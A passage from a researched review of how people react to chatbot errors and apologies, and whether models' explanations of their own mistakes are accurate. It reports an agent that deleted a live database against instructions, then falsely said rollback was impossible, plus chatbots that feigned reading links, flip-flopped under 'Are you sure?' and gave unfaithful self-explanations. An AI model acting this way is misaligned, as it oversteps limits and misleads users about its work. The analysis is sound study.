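One likely reason is that people already knew the subject. They identified the sport correctly 91% of the time, so they could name good hockey words without seeing the program's bad ones. Unlike Kulesza and colleagues' participants, they also couldn't watch the program change as they corrected it. An explanation is more useful to someone who doesn't know what is missing, such as an owner who has never thought of "my taxes" as ambiguous.

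Explanations made people more frustrated with the program and less trusting of it, while being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Among people who saw explanations, 81% thought the program wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Lower trust was reasonable for a program that got about a quarter of messages wrong. In a second experiment, again with 180 people, the program was 94.4% accurate and explanations had no significant effect on frustration.

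Many people also expected the program to correct itself. In the first experiment, 53% of those who could not give feedback thought it would now get right a message it had previously got wrong. One participant said that it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it". Smith-Renner and colleagues found no sign that explanations encouraged this belief, though they had expected them to. Some users may therefore believe that a chatbot has learned from its mistake before it claims to have done so.

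### Making a vague explanation useful

In the robot experiments, people knew that the robot had failed, and the scripted explanations were true. A chatbot's wrong answer can look like a right one, and language models sometimes give false explanations of their errors. The robot results therefore apply best when the user has already noticed the mistake and the assistant has correctly identified its cause.

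Suppose the owner is in that position and the tax assistant writes, "Sorry, I didn't have enough context." This sounds like a missing-context explanation, but it doesn't tell the owner what context to provide. The assistant could improve it by adding the details that helped people repair the robots' failures:

| What to include | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|
| What went wrong | "I gave you the deadline for a personal return." |
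| The missing item | "I didn't know whether you meant your own return or the company's." |
| The next step | "If you meant the company's, tell me the form number on its last return." |

The form number helps because an owner who doesn't remember how the company is taxed can still find the number on last year's paperwork. An S corporation files Form 1120-S, so the assistant can work out the company's tax status from the number.

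The request should also make clear what a correct repair looks like, as the robot's did by specifying the shelf. The assistant could add, "Then check the date I give you against the tax agency's calendar for that kind of company," because it could still answer June 15 with the right form number.

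## Experiments with language models on apology, reliance and checking

An assistant can advise the owner to check the next date, but the owner may not bother. Experiments with language models, the technology behind current chatbots, come closer than most robot studies to measuring whether people check. Several recorded whether people opened another source or wanted to ask another question.

### Which apology people prefer

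In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people picked the better of two apologies in scripted chats between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one chat, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. In the third, it cited an article that didn't exist. Each time, the chatbot apologized after Alice pointed out the error.

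Every apology ended with the same correct answer. Before that answer, the rote version contained only "I'm sorry". The empathic version described the harm, such as time wasted on a false citation, and the explanatory version gave a cause for the error.

| Error | Cause in the explanatory apology | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | The chatbot hadn't allowed for the time zone | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
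| Stereotyped career advice | Its training data contain stereotypes | Empathic; no significant difference between the other two |
| Invented citation | It writes from patterns in its training data, without real-time verification | No significant preference |

Explanatory apologies ranked first when the researchers pooled the three errors, but the explanations gave different kinds of causes. The time zone explanation describes a single oversight that the chatbot has already corrected, while the citation explanation describes a fixed limit, and people didn't clearly prefer it to a bare "I'm sorry". People may like explanations more when the cause is specific and has already been fixed, but the study can't show this because each cause appeared with only one kind of error. The researchers themselves suggest that people don't know what to expect from an apology for a fabrication, since humans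 caught inventing things rarely apologise.

When participants chose an explanatory apology, they usually said they appreciated the explanation (51% of choices). They mentioned learning how to get better results in future, the reason closest to correction, in only 7% of choices. When they rejected an explanatory apology, they most often complained of unnecessary information (19%) or of excuses and shifted blame (12%). When they chose the rote version, they mostly liked that it was short (61%).

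These preferences don't show which apology would help anyone correct an error. In every chat, Alice had already found the mistake, the second answer was right, and she replied that it sounded right and thanked the chatbot. That reply makes least sense in the citation chat, where the chatbot had just invented an article and, in the explanatory version, admitted that it doesn't verify what it writes. The second article does exist, but Alice accepted the citation without looking it up, so she couldn't have known that. To measure correction, the researchers could have made the second citation false in half of the chats and counted how many people checked it.

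### People who blame the user

The same participants said how they would react if a chatbot made each mistake. For the reservation time, 12% attributed the mistake to the user's input or behaviour, as did 10% for the career advice and 4% for the invented citation. Judging by the decimals in the published figures, these are percentages of all 195 people recruited, or about 23, 20 and 8 people.

None of the chatbot's apologies had blamed Alice, so these people came up with something like a misunderstanding explanation themselves. But Alice was fictional, and they might judge their own prompts differently.

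Users who think their wording caused an error will probably reword the question. That works if they are right, as it would for the owner who asked about "my taxes". If they are wrong, they may keep improving the prompt without asking whether the chatbot is reliable. The invented article did not exist however the question was worded, so it is reassuring that few people blamed the user for that error.

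People were also more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other errors. After the invented citation, 20% accepted that AI has limits and 15% said they would use it differently. One person wasn't angry but would probably stop using the chatbot, "because I would expect it to make a mistake again". The difference in trust fits Weiner's law, since a time zone error seems easier to fix than a tendency to make things up.

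### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared a chatbot that corrected itself with one corrected by another source. Their 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. During the chat, Drew made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

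| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief, on a 7-point scale | Drew's trustworthiness, out of 7 | Drew's expertise, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were not significant, so self-correction apparently worked about as well as outside correction. Drew's credibility was significantly higher when it corrected itself, and Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging that credibility. But they measured credibility only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether self-correction prevented the damage or just reduced it. Judging by their statistics, they analysed about 102 of the 120 people.

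Drew probably had not earned this credibility. Participants praised its honesty and its willingness to check its claims, and one said that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Drew had done none of this, because the experimenters had planned both the error and the correction.

A real chatbot that catches its own mistake gives users some evidence of its ability. How much that should reassure them depends on what share of its mistakes it catches. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 10 of them false. If it corrects five of the false ones, 5 of the remaining 95 claims are false, or 5.3%. If it corrects only one, 9 of the remaining 99 are false, or 9.1%, barely below the original 10%. A user who sees one correction can't tell which of the two they are using. Drew's participants saw the chatbot correct the only false claim they were told about, so it looked better than either.

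Users still had some reason to find a self-correcting chatbot more credible, since it has shown more ability than one that needs someone else to correct it. But users may also believe a false correction. If the tax assistant wrote, "I was wrong about April 15. The deadline is June 15," the owner would see the same apparent honesty and still have the wrong date.

Rapport could make this worse. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who felt they had disclosed more to it changed their beliefs more (correlation of 0.38). This relationship was absent when the webpage or Dr. Kerry made the correction. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building rapport before correcting an error. But Drew's corrections were always true, so the experiment didn't test whether rapport also makes people believe false ones.

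### Explanations of answers

A convincing explanation can also lead people to accept an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Theta gave an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

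| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

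The last column shows that when Theta was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A follow-up question isn't always an objection, and Theta didn't reply to any, but people who have no more questions are unlikely to find an error by talking to the chatbot.

Whether explanations do more harm than good depends on how accurate the model is. Theta was right half the time, and people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw only sources and 51.5% when they also saw an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, these figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. There would be fewer wrong answers to catch, so accepting the right ones would matter more. Current chatbots do much better than 50% on most factual questions, so explanations are more useful overall than the experiment suggests, though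 they could still make the remaining errors harder to catch.

A few of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 70% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but only three questions had them, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

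Sources helped less than they could have because most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a link. People clicked just as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong. When it gave sources without an explanation, they clicked about 28% of the time in both cases. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people click more.

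In another, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then answered them again after using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong or telling ChatGPT to try again. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 attempts and switched from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence changed more often, rising in 19 attempts and falling in 8. Sources seemed more useful than follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

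### What carries over to explanations of errors

Theta explained why its answers were supposedly true, not why it had made an error. Users usually see an error explanation after they have lost some confidence in the answer, so the percentages in Kim and colleagues' experiment don't apply directly. But the explanation often comes with a new answer, such as June 15 in the tax example, and could make that answer more convincing without providing evidence for it.

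Contradictions may also be useful. The owner can scroll up to check the assistant's claim that they never mentioned the S corporation, but they can't check a claim that its training data caused the error. Even so, 9 of the 16 people in the smaller study thought ChatGPT's explanations gave a somewhat accurate account of how it had reached its answers. Kim and colleagues warn that users can't reliably judge this without access to the model's internal workings. People who believe an AI's explanations of its answers will probably believe its explanations of its errors too.

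### Who checks an answer

Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web. But in *The Decision to Verify*, the 199 participants could use any source, and a browser extension tracked which pages they opened. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. They opened such websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that judgment was a poor guide because it also led them to reject right answers.

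The more people trusted chatbots, the less they checked other sources. The researchers treat this trust as something people had before the experiment, but they measured it with a questionnaire afterwards. People who hadn't checked were less likely to have discovered the chatbot's errors, so not checking may partly explain their trust.

Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. For instance, if half the people using the neutral chatbot accepted a particular error, about two-thirds of those using the warm one would. The estimate is fairly uncertain, and people with the warm chatbot didn't get significantly fewer questions right. Each question had four options, and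 some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

The result about warmth is a reason to be cautious about apologies, which often come with friendly language. A warm apology could make a user more likely to accept a wrong second answer, even if the user checks as much as before. This is still a guess, because no one in this experiment received an apology.

Opening ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, but the researchers had made checking difficult. They deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. One question asked which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot answered French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. Someone who searched for this could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the error. The tax owner can check more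 reliably, because one official calendar gives the answer.

Encountering errors doesn't always change people's habits either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people respond to chatbots' false statements, 49% said their trust had stayed the same, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly.

A better-designed warning may help people focus their checking on wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a model showed its uncertainty at different levels of detail, and people could follow links or search the web. When the model showed its uncertainty about the answer as a whole, people did less outside checking if the answer was right than if it was wrong. A fixed-limit explanation might have the same effect if the assistant gave it only where it was likely to err. The version that people agreed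 with most was not the one they checked least, so researchers can't use agreement to measure checking.

### Wrong scores with an AI label

People may fail to correct an AI's error even when they have the information to spot it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right score. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI had. All of them then gave their own score.

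Teachers corrected lenient scores about equally well under either label. When the score was too harsh, their own scores were off by an average of 1.39 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as an AI's. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger. That figure uses their regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the plain difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. Both differences are small compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points, so on average teachers removed only about half of the error.

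The teachers' reasons are less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers saw in the AI. But teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague in both the harsh and lenient cases, and they gave these ratings after deciding on a score. Most also said they didn't want to use AI for grading, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Megalokonomou told Dolan, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Researchers relying on a trust questionnaire would probably have predicted the opposite of what the teachers did.

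Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

Teachers rated a colleague differently depending on whether the score was harsh or lenient, but they rated the AI much the same in both cases. Goulas and colleagues infer that people see algorithms as fixed, rule-based systems. If so, users may find it hard to believe that an AI's error had a temporary cause. The experiment didn't test this, because the AI never explained its score.

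### From noticing an error to objecting

*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on pushback. Its 180 participants read text from a language model and could write follow-up requests. For half of them, the model first asked clarifying questions. The experimenters put errors into some of the responses, recorded whether participants reported them, and asked at the end whether participants had noticed them.

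| Outcome for responses with errors | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% |
| Noticed the error | 50% | 40% |
| Reported the error | 38% | 30% |

People reported about three-quarters of the errors they noticed, whether or not the model asked clarifying questions. So the questions seem to have made people less likely to notice errors, rather than less willing to report them. Perhaps people read less carefully once the model had asked what they wanted. Each group had only 180 faulty responses, so by a rough calculation, differences of eight to ten points could still be due to chance.

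The difference between noticing and suspecting was much larger. People who said they had noticed an error reported it 72% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected one reported it 1% of the time and agreed with the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. These figures depend on what people remembered, or were willing to admit, at the end of the study, but they suggest that many users with doubts keep quiet. Such users may benefit most from an explanation that specifies exactly what to check.

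An explanation that attributes an error to a misunderstanding resembles a clarifying question, because both show the chatbot trying to work out what the user meant. It could therefore make people less careful with the next answer. But users who receive such an explanation usually know that an error has occurred, whereas participants in *Is That Clear?* had to discover errors themselves.

No experiment seems to have compared fixed-limit, missing-context and misunderstanding explanations and measured whether people then object or check. The weight-estimation task, in which blaming the data restored some reliance, used similar explanations but measured only how far people followed the advice. The experiments above that measured checking or follow-up requests didn't vary the explanation of an error. *Who's Sorry Now* varied the explanation but measured preferences.

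In a direct test, an assistant could give everyone the same wrong tax date, followed by one of the three explanations, matched in tone and approximate length. The assistant would then give a second date, right for half of the people and wrong for the rest. The experimenters would record who objected to the second date, whether it was right or wrong, who looked it up, and who supplied the missing fact.

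Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose one explanation leads 38% of people to object to the wrong second date and another leads 30% to do so, the same gap as in *Is That Clear?*. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the 5% significance level, gives

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.08² ≈ 546

Testing three explanations would require about 1,640 people who see a wrong second date and another 1,640 who see a right one. That total of about 3,280 is more than twice the 1,339 teachers in the largest experiment here.

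## Records of real conversations and reported incidents

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but there are published records of what users do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations took place between April 2023 and April 2024 on a free website whose users had agreed to share them. Erdal found 24 in which a user noticed an error and pursued it over several messages, and analysed six in detail.

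### How users pursue an error

The most direct of the four practices Erdal describes is to challenge the claim. Some users did this tentatively ("isn't it 8758 not 11195?") and others flatly ("that is incorrect"). One told the model it had named the wrong hymn but withheld the right title, as a teacher might.

Users also tested the model with questions they could already answer. One user followed a link to an ancient Greek text and couldn't find the lines the model had quoted from it. The user then asked for the full passage, got the same lines again, and left.

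Other users asked why the error had happened, and usually suggested a cause themselves, as in "did you hallucinate?" Some only complained. One user wrote, after getting three dead links, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister."

| Error | Cause the model gave | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number for an asteroid | It may have mixed up two facts from its training data | Asked for a new description, with the right number in the request |
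| Wrong facts about a court case | None | Pasted in 175 words of correct information |
| Wrong title and lyrics for a hymn | The hymn has many versions | Supplied the lyrics |
| Quotation missing from the linked page | None | Tested the model and left |
| Download links that didn't work | It had made them up | Complained and left |
| Support links that didn't work | The link may have changed since it "last checked" | Changed the subject |

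The hymn conversation contains the closest thing to a missing-context explanation. The model suggested that the user might have another version in mind and asked for the lyrics, and the user supplied three verses. Such an explanation should lead users to supply the missing information, as this user did, but here it was almost certainly false. Erdal reports that the lyrics the model had given don't appear anywhere on the internet, so they were probably not another version of the hymn. The user also gained little, because they had known the right lyrics all along.

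The user with the court case supplied information even though the model hadn't said what caused its errors. After two short corrections each led to another wrong paragraph, the user pasted in a passage from a law journal. The model's next paragraph repeated the passage accurately, but the one after that made a false claim about the patient's family that the passage contradicted. Supplying information once may not be enough to prevent further errors, even when missing information is the cause.

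### One exchange from start to finish

The asteroid conversation has the longest discussion of what caused an error. The user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix, and the model began by giving its number as 11195. The user asked if the number was 8758 instead. The model apologised and agreed but didn't explain the mistake, so the user asked why it had said 11195 and whether it had hallucinated, the usual term for an AI making something up.

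The model replied that this was not a hallucination but "an error in the information provided", and recommended double-checking such numbers. The user still thought it might have hallucinated. The model answered that an AI can't hallucinate because it has no sensations, and this time attributed the mistake to an error in processing the information.

When the user pointed out that AI hallucination is well known, the model correctly described it as an AI generating incorrect output. The model had just generated incorrect output itself, but it still called this an error and not a hallucination "in the human sense".

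The user then asked where the model had found the incorrect information. The model replied that it had no specific source for it, had possibly mixed up two facts from its training data, and couldn't check current sources. The user dropped the subject and asked for a brief overview of "Perdix (8758)".

Over four replies, the model blamed its error first on the information, then on its own processing, and then on its training data. Its most useful statement was that it couldn't check current sources, since that limit is fixed and is a good reason to check the rest of the description elsewhere. The user corrected only the number, which they had known since their first objection, and then asked the same model for another description. The transcript doesn't show whether they checked the rest elsewhere.

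### Explanations that follow the question

Erdal calls this "performative accountability". A language model writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, so when a user demands an explanation, it writes something that sounds like one. Erdal argues that the model has no memory of why it wrote the wrong answer, so its explanation may be no more accurate than the answer was. For example, the model that said a link might have changed since it "last checked" had never checked the link.

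The court case shows that a model can agree with a correction and then contradict it. The case concerned Nancy B., a lucid patient who chose to stop her treatment. When the user objected that she had made the choice herself, the model wrote "You are correct" and then described her as in a coma and unable to decide. Later, the user asked for a new paragraph that left out her family, without saying that the model's claim about them was false. The model rewrote the paragraph with no apology or explanation.

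Erdal cites an experiment by Pütz and Esposito that shows the same pattern with a simple fact. ChatGPT said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised, said it had misspoken and correctly called the number prime. When asked whether it was sure now, it apologised again and returned to the wrong answer.

The models didn't always agree with users, though. In the hymn conversation, the model twice accepted that it was wrong when the user gave no alternative, then rejected the correct title when the user supplied it. Five of the six conversations used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. Erdal expects newer systems to produce fewer dead links because they can search the web, but that wouldn't necessarily make their explanations of other errors more accurate.

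When an AI accepts a user's suggested explanation for an error, it can also confirm a mistaken belief. After several download links failed, one user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The model said they were and apologised for misleading the user, who called this a "dick move" and left. The links were fake, but the model's answer made them sound like a deliberate trick. A more useful answer would have mentioned that the user's first message, a long prompt meant to get around the model's rules, told it to make up an answer whenever it didn't know one. That instruction probably contributed to the error, and the user could have removed it.

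Admitting an error, even mildly, can make it seem worse. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, describes a chat in which ChatGPT invented a study showing that tweets increase citations, then called this a mistake. The writer felt that the admission turned what had been merely "bullshit" into a lie.

### Counting objections

The 24 conversations show that some users pursue errors persistently, but not how common this is. One of Erdal's searches illustrates why the rate is hard to measure. It covered English conversations with at least six messages and no code blocks, and looked for user messages that began with words such as "no", "but" or "actually", or had a word such as "wrong" or "mistake" in the first sentence. It matched 13,055 of 440,740 messages (3.0%), and the matches came from 7.8% of the conversations.

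Neither figure measures how often users push back. Many messages that begin with "but" aren't objections, and the search missed objections phrased in other ways, including the asteroid user's first one. It also required six messages, which excluded people who gave up after the first wrong answer. Erdal inspected several hundred matches and found only four conversations in which the user pursued an identifiable error over several messages.

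Even a perfect count of objections would be hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were wrong. Suppose users object to 3% of a model's answers and are right every time. The model could be wrong 3% of the time, with users catching every error, or wrong 30% of the time, with users missing nine out of ten errors. *Is That Clear?* could calculate the share of errors that users caught because it planted the errors. In ordinary chat logs, an unnoticed error looks the same as a correct answer, and most checking happens outside the chat, where the logs don't record it.

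### The database that could be restored

Published incidents are no better for estimating frequency, because people publish conversations that went unusually badly. But they sometimes show whether the AI's explanation of its error was true, and what the user did before finding out.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

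Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the damage. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him that a rollback to an earlier version was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version of the database.

This was false, as Lemkin wrote: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

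Lemkin seems at first to have believed the agent's false claim that he could not roll back the changes. The Stack points out that Replit's own guide said a rollback would reverse database changes, though the guide was describing the development environment and Lemkin had lost live data. He said he would never trust Replit again. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported this remark and repeated the agent's claim as fact. Lemkin then tried the rollback anyway, which Vanlightly's post about AI failures describes as going against the agent's advice.

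The agent's explanation that it had panicked when it deleted the database gave Lemkin nothing to act on. Its claim that a rollback was impossible mattered more, because it gave him a reason not to try one. If, for example, rebuilding the database would take 50 hours and trying a rollback would take half an hour, trying it would be worthwhile as long as the agent had more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This assumes that a rollback would work whenever the agent was wrong. A rollback also discards later changes, so a careful user would copy those first.

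According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If it didn't know, it could have said, "I don't know of a way to restore the data." That would have been true and given him a reason to read the guide or contact the company.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. These changes address what the agent was able to do, which the agent didn't mention when it blamed panic and bad judgment. A user who took that explanation literally might have given the agent stricter instructions, but Lemkin had already told it not to make changes.

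### Apologies that repeat the error

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a chat in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. ChatGPT discussed the essays as if it had read them. She became suspicious when it quoted lines she hadn't written and claimed to have opened links that didn't work. It kept apologising and making things up, and eventually called itself "careless and dishonest".

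The AI researcher Gary Marcus rejects that description in *LLMs*, arguing that language models have no intentions and so can't really lie, and that this one probably wasn't reading the links at all. If it wasn't, ChatGPT could have explained the error accurately and offered an easy workaround by writing, "I can't open these links. Please paste the text here."

When the AI called itself careless, it suggested that it could have read the essays if it had tried harder, so asking again seemed reasonable. Its admission of dishonesty made a failure of competence look like one of integrity. Taking full responsibility for dishonesty worked badly in the experiments with the accountant, so the confession may have damaged trust without giving Guinzburg anything she could use.

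The laptop conversation in WildChat allows a rough comparison between admitting a limit and apologising. When the user asked the model to read the laptop's manual, the model said it didn't have access to it. The user replied "Got it" and asked for a link to the support page instead. The model gave a dead link, then two more links, each with an apology, and the user tried all three before giving up. The model never said that it had no web access and so couldn't have checked the links. This is only one conversation, and the two requests were different, but the user lost less time when the model admitted its limit than when it apologised and sent another link.

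Even a true limit can mislead people if the model states it too broadly. In *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?* (Blackbird Writers), a writer describes waiting three days for a chatbot to finish some edits. It then admitted that it hadn't started and said it was not designed for long-term analysis. The writer told it to do the edits immediately, and it finished in less than five minutes. The limit may have been real, since many chatbots can't work between messages, but it didn't prevent the chatbot from editing on the spot. A user who believed the explanation might have hired a proofreader instead of telling the chatbot to start.

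Nobody knows what Lemkin or Guinzburg would have done after a different explanation. Researchers could look for patterns in larger collections, such as the newer version of WildChat, which has 4.8 million conversations. But if Erdal is right, the explanation depends partly on how the user objects. If users who get a confession leave more often than users who are told about a missing fact, the confession may have driven them away, or they may have got it because they were already angry enough to accuse the model of lying. To separate these possibilities, a chat service would have to choose at random which true explanation each user sees.

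## Tests of whether models' explanations of their errors are true

A chat service would need to know which explanations are true before it could choose at random among the true ones. A model's own account of its error is weak evidence because, as Erdal argues, the account is new text that continues the conversation and only has to sound plausible.

When the owner asks why the assistant said April 15, the conversation contains the original question, the wrong date and the complaint, but not the calculations that produced the date. Many systems store and reuse some intermediate results of those calculations, so the model has some access to its earlier processing. But ordinary training doesn't require an explanation to match that processing.

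*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it couldn't provide links to its sources. It replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, the chatbot wrote that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions to leave out links, and that it shouldn't have made the claims about copyright. The second explanation may be true, but the user had no way of telling. In another example, a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man. Gemini attributed the mistake to "a subconscious bias on my part", as a person might.

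Even a correct explanation may not lead to a repair. In Chacón Sartori (2026), *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, language models worked on two technical tuning tasks and explained their choices. Their actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points, when they could observe little about what caused their results, but the explanations did better by 30 points when they could observe more. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so coherence did not help distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

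### Explanations of 603 sets of guesses

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, and to state their confidence. The writers were a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Lee then revealed who had written each one and asked the models what had led to their guesses.

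Only 4 of the 603 explanations cited an external cause, such as a misleading text. Three of the four came from DeepSeek V4, which also mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model. The middle columns of the table cover sessions in which the models got no background information about the texts. The last column also includes two other versions of the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Sessions with an error | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
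|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 3 of 36 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 5 of 17 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 20 of 40 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 34 of 42 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 35 of 42 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 39 of 42 | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, yet its explanations were the most self-critical, and 108 of the 114 began by thanking the user. Brianne Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgment.

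That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek V4. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones tended to mention stereotyping more often. Still, the result shows that a very unreliable model can produce a fluent confession, so a confession is a poor reason to trust a model.

DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may also have been right, since the model usually attributed the teenager's formal answer to the 28-year-old woman, as a stereotype about formal writing would predict. But anyone who had seen the texts, the guesses and the true ages could have made the same diagnosis, so it isn't evidence that the model could inspect its own processing.

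In another version of the task, Brianne Lee reminded the models before they guessed that writers may adapt their style to their audience. The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek V4's, which was 23% without it and 18% with it. A user who responded to DeepSeek V4's diagnosis by adding such a reminder to the next request would probably have gained nothing.

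The low rate of external blame is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee asked what led to the guess after every session, including those without errors, and that wording already points towards the model's reasoning. A program then sorted the explanations by word patterns. It counted any word beginning with "stereotyp-", whether or not the model was blaming itself, and would have missed "I assumed that formal writing meant an adult". Lee used only three texts, all in English and on one topic, and chose them because they went against stereotypes. In ordinary conversations, models may blame missing or ambiguous information much more often, as one did in the exchange about the hymn.

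### Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can test an explanation if it implies that the model would have answered differently under other conditions. To do this, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked each question once with a user's suggested answer and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in the four other attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the attempts without it.

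The model also had to state at the end of its answer what it had relied on. Its statement counted as an omission if it left out a suggestion that had influenced the answer, and as a false attribution if it named one that had made no difference.

Nine of eleven frontier models omitted 69% to 99% of influential suggestions from their explanations. The other two omitted fewer, but more often credited suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 omitted 45% of influential suggestions and falsely credited 23% of the others, while GPT-5 mini omitted 29% and falsely credited 65%.

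Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the models' own answers. The researchers changed only the final statement, naming the information if the test had shown it was influential and writing "none" otherwise.

| Model | Omissions, before and after training | False attributions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 14% | 1%, 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 6% | 21%, 14% |
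| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66%, 7% | 14%, 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56%, 19% | 19%, 12% |

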